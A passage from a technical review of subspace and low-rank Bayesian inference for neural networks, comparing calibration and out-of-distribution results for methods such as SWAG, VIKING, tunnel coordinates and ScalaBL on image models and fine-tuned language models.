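Zhou and Biyik (2026) separately compare trajectory and random directions in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. Their network scores short stretches of a simulated robot's movement and learns from answers about which of two stretches is better. They represent the subspace coordinates with a Gaussian and update it after each answer using an extended Kalman filter, which treats the network as linear near its current estimate.

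On one walking task, directions from an SVD of SGD iterates gave a good test log-likelihood even in small subspaces. Random directions needed more dimensions but eventually matched or beat them. This fits how an SVD orders directions, from most movement to least. Later SVD directions therefore add less, while each new random direction is on average as useful as the one before. The test used only three random seeds.

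Zhou and Biyik also measured calibration on this task, using a subspace of trajectory directions that normally had 200 dimensions. Their method had a lower ECE than a deep ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling, but the deep ensemble had the best Brier score. They did not report ECE separately for random directions, so this result supports subspace inference more than it supports building the subspace from the trajectory.

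The basis can still matter with over a hundred directions. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) compared Laplace approximations in 120-dimensional subspaces of a small Fashion-MNIST classifier. The ECE was 0.027 when the subspace consisted of individual weights chosen by magnitude and 0.019 with the optimal Laplace subspace, with standard errors of about 0.002. This comparison did not include trajectory directions either.

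### Curved and learned subspaces

A plane through a low-loss curve also contains many bad networks. Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025), in *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes*, replace the plane's coordinates with "tunnel" coordinates. One coordinate gives the position along the curve, and the others give the distance from it in perpendicular directions. The prior is uniform along the curve and Gaussian around it, so it favors networks near the curve, whereas an ordinary Gaussian prior on the plane does not take the curve into account.

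They trained all of the curve's control points instead of fixing the two ends, and compared the result with the earlier curve method and with NUTS over all the weights. The table gives the average test log-likelihood (higher is better).

| Dataset | All weights | Earlier curve method | Tunnel, K = 2 | Tunnel, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airfoil | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| bike sharing | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
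| concrete | 0.09 | −0.29 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| energy | 2.18 | 1.59 | 1.74 | 1.70 |
| yacht | 2.90 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

The tunnel came closer to full sampling on four of the five datasets, but a substantial gap remained on most of them even with 20 dimensions. These results reflect a new curve, new coordinates and a new prior together. In a separate test on simulated data, Dold and colleagues switched from the flat subspace to the tunnel and changed nothing else. Predictions were about equally good, but the sampler produced a larger number of effectively independent draws. The new coordinates therefore seem to help the sampler more than they improve the model.

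*Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) replaces straight directions with a small set of coordinates learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. To collect weights for training the autoencoder, the method starts several copies of a trained network, pushes each one repeatedly in its own random direction, and runs a few steps of gradient descent after every push to bring the loss back down. Decoding points between the original network and the end of each path in the learned coordinates gives new networks.

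On a one-dimensional regression problem, the learned coordinates reproduced the uncertainty well, but a plain SVD of the same collected weights estimated it poorly. The low-loss region was too curved for a flat subspace, even one built from good networks. These weights were spread out much more deliberately than ordinary SGD snapshots are, so the curvature may matter less for a subspace that stays close to one solution.

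Better coordinates did not reliably improve calibration. The learned posterior had a lower NLL than SWAG on four of six UCI classification datasets, but each method had the lower ECE on three. On CIFAR-10, where the posterior covered only the last two layers, the learned posterior had a much lower NLL than SWAG (0.70 against 1.97) but a higher ECE (9.3% against 3.5%). SWAG's NLL on CIFAR-10 is far worse here than in other studies, so this comparison is a poor guide to how well SWAG can do.

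### Directions that SGD doesn't explore

The full weight space can also be divided by how its directions affect the training loss. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) stacks the loss gradients of all N training examples as the rows of a matrix J. If Ju = 0 for a direction u, a small step along u leaves the loss on every training example unchanged. These directions form the kernel of J. The directions perpendicular to them form what the paper calls the image, which consists of all linear combinations of the training gradients.

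For example, if x₁ = x₂ in every training example for the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, then every gradient points along (1, 1), and the direction (1, −1) is in the kernel. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount changes no training prediction, but it changes the prediction for an input with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1.

SGD adds up training gradients, so in this example it always changes both weights equally. Without weight decay, the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. An SVD of the iterates therefore finds no variance along (1, −1), although the posterior is as wide as the prior in that direction. The same happens to weights attached to pixels that are always black, but the kernel also includes combinations of weights that individually move a great deal.

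The kernel can be very large. Fadel and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with about 220,000 weights and 50,000 training examples, so the kernel has at least 170,000 dimensions. The argument is less strict for a real network than for a linear one, because the gradients change as the weights move. SGD can therefore move into directions that were in the kernel earlier, which may be why trajectory directions produced wider intervals away from the data in the regression test of Izmailov and colleagues.

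Active directions have the same limitation because they also come from gradients at training inputs. Calculating the basis of the optimal Laplace subspace from the test inputs avoids it, because gradients at those inputs can have large components in the kernel.

VIKING uses a Gaussian over all the weights with two widths, one for the kernel and one for the image. Variational inference fits the center and both widths. Sampling a network means generating random noise for all the weights, separating it into its kernel and image parts, and multiplying each part by its width. An exact separation requires solving a system with one equation per training example, so Fadel and colleagues work through the data in batches. This still adds considerable computation to training.

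The table compares the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images across VIKING, SWAG and an earlier method that varies the weights only within the kernel. KMNIST contains Japanese characters and EMNIST contains handwritten letters. The figures for SWAG and the earlier method come from a previous paper with the same setup.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | SWAG | Kernel only | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
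| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.917 | 0.899 | 0.972 |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.965 |
| MNIST | EMNIST | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.913 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.685 | 0.914 | 0.898 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.655 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST | 0.751 | 0.928 | 0.830 |

For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, both methods that vary the weights within the kernel do far better than SWAG. This fits the idea that SGD iterates leave out much of the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't a clean test, because VIKING also trains the center differently and SWAG's diagonal part also varies the weights along some kernel directions.

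The advantage is smaller on familiar images. VIKING had a lower NLL than SWAG on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a slightly higher one on Fashion-MNIST (0.332 against 0.327). The published ECE values for SWAG, between 0.69 and 0.79, must be wrong. On MNIST, SWAG's accuracy and mean confidence were both 0.982, so its ECE can't exceed 0.036, the sum of their distances from 1.

Moving freely within the kernel can worsen predictions on ordinary test images. The kernel-only method had an NLL of 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.64 on CIFAR-10, several times worse than SWAG. Small steps along a kernel direction leave the training losses unchanged but can still alter predictions for new images of the same kind, and large steps can change the training losses too. The width therefore has to be set carefully, but SGD iterates hardly move in these directions, so they provide almost no information about what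 it should be.

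## Evidence from fine-tuned large models

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task, and for large models it usually leaves nearly all the weights fixed. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used version, a pretrained weight matrix W₀ stays as it is and training learns only a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, then B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. With rank r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

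Only A and B change during training, so a snapshot only needs to store them. In LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model with 7 billion weights, they typically contain about 4.5 million numbers in total. Twenty snapshots take 0.36 GB, while 20 copies of the whole model would take 560 GB. LoRA doesn't reduce the computation needed for prediction.

Averaging LoRA weights can distort the correction BA that they apply to the model. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, so some of the movement between snapshots may have no effect on the model. If A and B are single numbers, the snapshots (1, 4) and (4, 1) both give a correction of 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25. Snapshots from one run are probably too similar for an error this large.

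### SWAG on LoRA weights

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) applied SWAG to LLaMA-2-7B in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They held the learning rate at half the maximum used in fine-tuning, generally saved the LoRA weights once per epoch, and averaged the predictions from 15 weight samples. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions about school science and common sense. Each table cell gives ECE in percent, then NLL.

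| Dataset | LoRA | SWA | SWAG | Ensemble of 5 | MultiSWAG, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 9.1 / 0.68 | 14.9 / 1.00 | 4.8 / 0.60 | 9.0 / 0.68 | 4.7 / 0.49 |
| CommonsenseQA | 6.4 / 0.69 | 14.2 / 0.89 | 11.0 / 0.79 | 4.5 / 0.65 | 4.7 / 0.59 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.3 / 0.68 | 14.2 / 1.06 | 6.5 / 0.62 | 6.6 / 0.67 | 6.4 / 0.53 |
| ARC-Challenge | 30.3 / 1.14 | 27.9 / 1.87 | 10.9 / 1.12 | 5.3 / 1.08 | 4.9 / 0.91 |

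Averaging the weights raised accuracy on every dataset (from 77.9% to 81.2% on OpenBookQA) but also raised NLL substantially. Sampling around the average (SWAG) reversed about half of that increase on CommonsenseQA and brought NLL slightly below that of ordinary LoRA on the other three datasets. Compared with ordinary LoRA, SWAG improved ECE on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy but worsened it on CommonsenseQA.

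The 30.3% accuracy for ordinary LoRA on ARC-Challenge is probably an error. Its standard error over three runs is 19.4 percentage points, which would fit two runs near 11% and one near 69%. Yet the NLL hardly varied between runs. SWAG's apparent improvement on that dataset is therefore unreliable.

An ensemble of five LoRA models improved NLL by at most 0.06, which surprised Onal and colleagues. The five models share all their pretrained weights, so their predictions may differ less than those of networks trained from scratch. MultiSWAG improved NLL by 0.10 to 0.23, but it takes five training runs.

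Onal and colleagues also tested the OpenBookQA models on four other question sets. SWAG was more accurate than ordinary LoRA on all four, but its calibration was worse. On law questions, for example, its ECE was 20.1%, compared with 15.2% for ordinary LoRA. Its uncertainty was also less useful for identifying questions from an unfamiliar set, with an AUROC of 0.84 for the law questions, compared with 0.92 for ordinary LoRA and 0.97 for the ensemble. The claim that SWAG is more robust to distribution shift therefore holds for accuracy but not for calibration.

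### Depth estimation

In *Parameter-efficient Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty-aware Depth Estimation*, Paul, Quercia and colleagues (2024) applied SWAG to Depth Anything, a model that estimates the distance to every point in a photograph. They varied only a small set of weights, such as LoRA corrections, a similar correction for convolutional layers, or the biases alone. Starting from a published fine-tuned model, they trained for 20 more epochs and saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, five per epoch. They did not compare different spacings.

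A checkpoint ensemble, which averages the saved checkpoints' predictions, and the diagonal version of SWAG both improved NLL over the original model by similar amounts. Fitting a Gaussian to the checkpoints therefore added almost nothing over averaging their predictions. The full version of SWAG had numerical problems on the indoor photographs, and some of its results there are missing.

Paul and colleagues got the best NLL from what they call a deep ensemble, even though it had only five networks. But all five started from the same published model and were trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, so they were much more alike than the members of an ordinary deep ensemble.

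The calibration test was to rank pixels by the spread of the sampled predictions and check whether the most certain pixels had lower errors. On this test, the ensemble did worst when only the small sets of weights varied, and full SWAG did best on roughly the most certain half of the pixels when it varied the biases. The test shows whether uncertainty is higher where errors are larger, but not whether it is the right size, because multiplying every spread by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. The test sets were also small, with only 130 images each.

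### Uncertainty in a small inner matrix

Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence*, reduced the number of uncertain weights further by placing a small square matrix R between two fixed ones:

$$W = W_0 + BRA$$

A and B come from the r leading directions of the SVD of the pretrained matrix W₀, and training changes only the r² entries of R. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger models and added a Laplace approximation as an alternative to SWAG.

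This is subspace inference in which the coordinates z are the entries of all the inner matrices. The correction is linear in R, so averaging snapshots of R also averages the corrections, which avoids the problem with averaging LoRA weights. The directions come from the pretrained weights, and SWAG estimates the spread from the iterates. In the 2019 method, the iterates determine the directions instead, and the spread comes from the likelihood.

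The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on four classification tasks: whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence implies another (RTE), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). Each cell again gives ECE in percent, then NLL.

| Method | Numbers stored for the posterior | CoLA | MRPC | RTE | SST-2 |
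|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | – | 12.5 / 0.93 | 8.6 / 0.73 | 12.5 / 1.07 | 3.2 / 0.20 |
| SWAG on LoRA weights, rank 8 | 9.4 million | 3.7 / 0.35 | 4.8 / 0.32 | 7.8 / 0.39 | 3.0 / 0.14 |
| Inner matrices, rank 16, no posterior | – | 9.6 / 0.52 | 7.9 / 0.45 | 9.7 / 0.64 | 3.2 / 0.16 |
| SWAG on inner matrices, rank 16 | 0.3 million | 4.6 / 0.37 | 4.7 / 0.30 | 7.3 / 0.45 | 2.5 / 0.15 |
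| Laplace on inner matrices, rank 16 | 0.07 million | 4.0 / 0.37 | 4.7 / 0.26 | 5.9 / 0.30 | 1.4 / 0.13 |

SWAG reduced ECE when applied to either set of weights, and the reduction was about as large with the smaller set, which needed a thirtieth of the storage. Laplace matched or beat SWAG on the inner matrices in every column and required less storage.

The correlations between weights seem to matter for ordinary LoRA. On CoLA, SWAG with only its diagonal part had an ECE of 12.2%, almost the same as without SWAG. With 20 stored deviations, the ECE fell to 3.2%. On the inner matrices, the diagonal part alone already reached 6.8%, and five deviations gave the lowest ECE, 3.8%. Part of the improvement may come from a wider posterior. The covariance formula that Marszałek and colleagues print omits SWAG's division by the number of deviations minus one, and if their code omits it too, storing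 more deviations also widens the posterior.

The posterior did not clearly help detect unfamiliar text. Dubovik and colleagues trained models on CoLA and tested them on sentences from MRPC and SST-2. SWAG on the inner matrices gave an AUROC of 0.73 on MRPC and 0.74 on SST-2, compared with 0.70 and 0.84 without a posterior. SWAG on ordinary LoRA weights gave 0.44 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

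On LLaMA-2-7B, SWAG was clearly weaker than Laplace on two of three datasets. With rank-64 inner matrices, its ECE on ARC-Challenge was 20.5%, against 7.9% for Laplace. Dubovik and colleagues conclude that the choice of inference method matters for large models, but other settings also differed. They collected SWAG's iterates at a tenth of the original learning rate, which would shrink the iterates' spread. They started SWAG at epoch 10 but fitted Laplace at epoch 5, when the model was less overconfident. They also tuned Laplace's prior width on the training data, and SWAG had no equivalent step.

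They also compared several fixed bases using Laplace. On ARC-Easy with rank 32, the SVD basis gave 82% accuracy and a random basis only 38%, where guessing gives about 25%. But the basis also limits what fine-tuning can learn, so this gap mostly shows that random directions make a poor model. It is weak evidence about which directions matter for estimating uncertainty. None of the bases came from SGD iterates.

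### A subspace learned during fine-tuning

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, use no stored iterates at all. Their method, ScalaBL, puts just r uncertain numbers between the two LoRA matrices:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$$

Each entry of s scales one column of B and the matching row of A. ScalaBL gives each entry a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, and learns these by variational inference at the same time as A and B, so the subspace changes throughout training. The penalty for departing from the prior has a tuned weight that acts much like a temperature.

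With r = 8, Qwen2.5-7B has 57 corrected matrices, so it has 456 uncertain coordinates. Their means and variances add 912 parameters to LoRA's 3.8 million. The table gives ECE in percent for this model and for Qwen2.5-32B, which has about four times as many weights. LoRA here includes weight decay, and each ensemble has three members.

| Dataset | 7B: LoRA | Ensemble | ScalaBL | 32B: LoRA | Ensemble | ScalaBL |
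|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-Small | 20.0 | 19.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Winogrande-Medium | 16.4 | 13.7 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.5 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.6 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| BoolQ | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

On the smaller model, ScalaBL cut the ECE by roughly half or more. BLoB, an earlier method with a Gaussian over every entry of A, had a slightly lower ECE on five of the six datasets, but it added 1.6 million parameters. On the larger model, ordinary LoRA was already much better calibrated, and ScalaBL improved little on it. The ensemble had a lower ECE than ScalaBL on five datasets, but it needed three training runs.

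Samplawski and colleagues also froze A at random values. ECE stayed within about a point of the version with a learned A on four of the six datasets, but accuracy on Winogrande-Medium dropped from 81% to 75%. As with the random basis in the inner-matrix tests, learning good directions seems to matter more for accuracy than for calibration.

### Are stored iterates needed?

All three groups tested LLaMA-2-7B on the same three datasets, so their results are roughly comparable. The table gives ECE in percent without and with each method's posterior.

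| Method | Results from | Uncertain coordinates | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG on LoRA weights | Onal and colleagues | 4.5 million | 9.1 → 4.8 | 8.3 → 6.5 | unclear → 10.9 |
| SWAG on inner matrices, rank 64 | Dubovik and colleagues | 0.9 million | 14.4 → 10.7 | 14.1 → 5.1 | 29.9 → 20.5 |
| Laplace on inner matrices, rank 8, with A and B also trained | Dubovik and colleagues | 8,192 | 16.4 → 6.5 | 11.8 → 4.6 | 27.1 → 6.4 |
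| ScalaBL | Samplawski and colleagues | 520 | 13.9 → 3.6 | 11.8 → 3.5 | 29.8 → 9.8 |

The starting points differ so much that small differences between the final values mean little. Even so, the two methods that don't use stored iterates do at least as well overall as the two that do, and they need far fewer coordinates. Good calibration on these tasks therefore doesn't require stored iterates.

None of these experiments tests the method that Izmailov and colleagues proposed in 2019, which would take principal components of the LoRA iterates and evaluate the likelihood along them. With LoRA, storing the iterates would be easy, but evaluating the likelihood would still require repeated passes of the full model over the training data.

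Convenience is the better argument for SWAG. It needs no curvature calculation and no change to the training loss, while the Laplace method for LoRA ran out of memory on the 32-billion-weight model, even on an 80 GB GPU. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another convenient method, which adds Gaussian noise to a trained LoRA correction and searches for an acceptable noise level, with no further training.

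### Small tests, fixed weights and free-form text

The language-model comparisons omit temperature scaling. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) argues for weight uncertainty on the grounds that corrections applied after training often work less well under distribution shift. Temperature scaling is one such correction, which is a reason to include it in tests on shifted data, where SWAG on LoRA weights also did poorly.

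The test sets are small as well. The version of ARC-Challenge that Samplawski and colleagues used has about 300 test questions, and they sort predictions into 15 bins. If the confidences were spread evenly between 25% and 100%, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 6% by chance. Real predictions cluster at high confidence, which lowers this figure, but a difference between 5% and 8% on this dataset may be mostly noise.

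All these language-model posteriors cover only the fine-tuning weights, so they describe what the fine-tuning data leave uncertain, assuming the pretrained weights are right. If the pretrained model has learned something false and fine-tuning doesn't correct it, every draw from the posterior is likely to repeat the mistake with similar confidence.

Much less is known about free-form text. In the multiple-choice tests, the model assigns probabilities to a few answer letters, so ECE is easy to compute. A written answer can have many wordings, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Two draws may produce different first words and still give the same answer.

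In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) train several LoRA corrections that differ in rank, learning rate, the layers they modify and the sample of training data. They group written answers by meaning and record the lowest and highest probability that any version of the model gives to each meaning. The system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability for its meaning exceeds the highest probability for every other meaning.

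One study tested models with 7 to 9 billion weights on two question-answering datasets, CoQA and TriviaQA. Its method used disagreement between fine-tuned versions of a model to choose which questions to answer. When each method answered the same share of questions, this one was more accurate than both a Laplace approximation over LoRA weights and a method that measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The advantage was up to 19 percentage points on CoQA and 9.5 on TriviaQA. This is evidence that disagreement between fine-tuned versions can help determine when a model should answer. However, the versions came from deliberately varied training runs, and snapshots from a single run may not disagree enough to give the same benefit.
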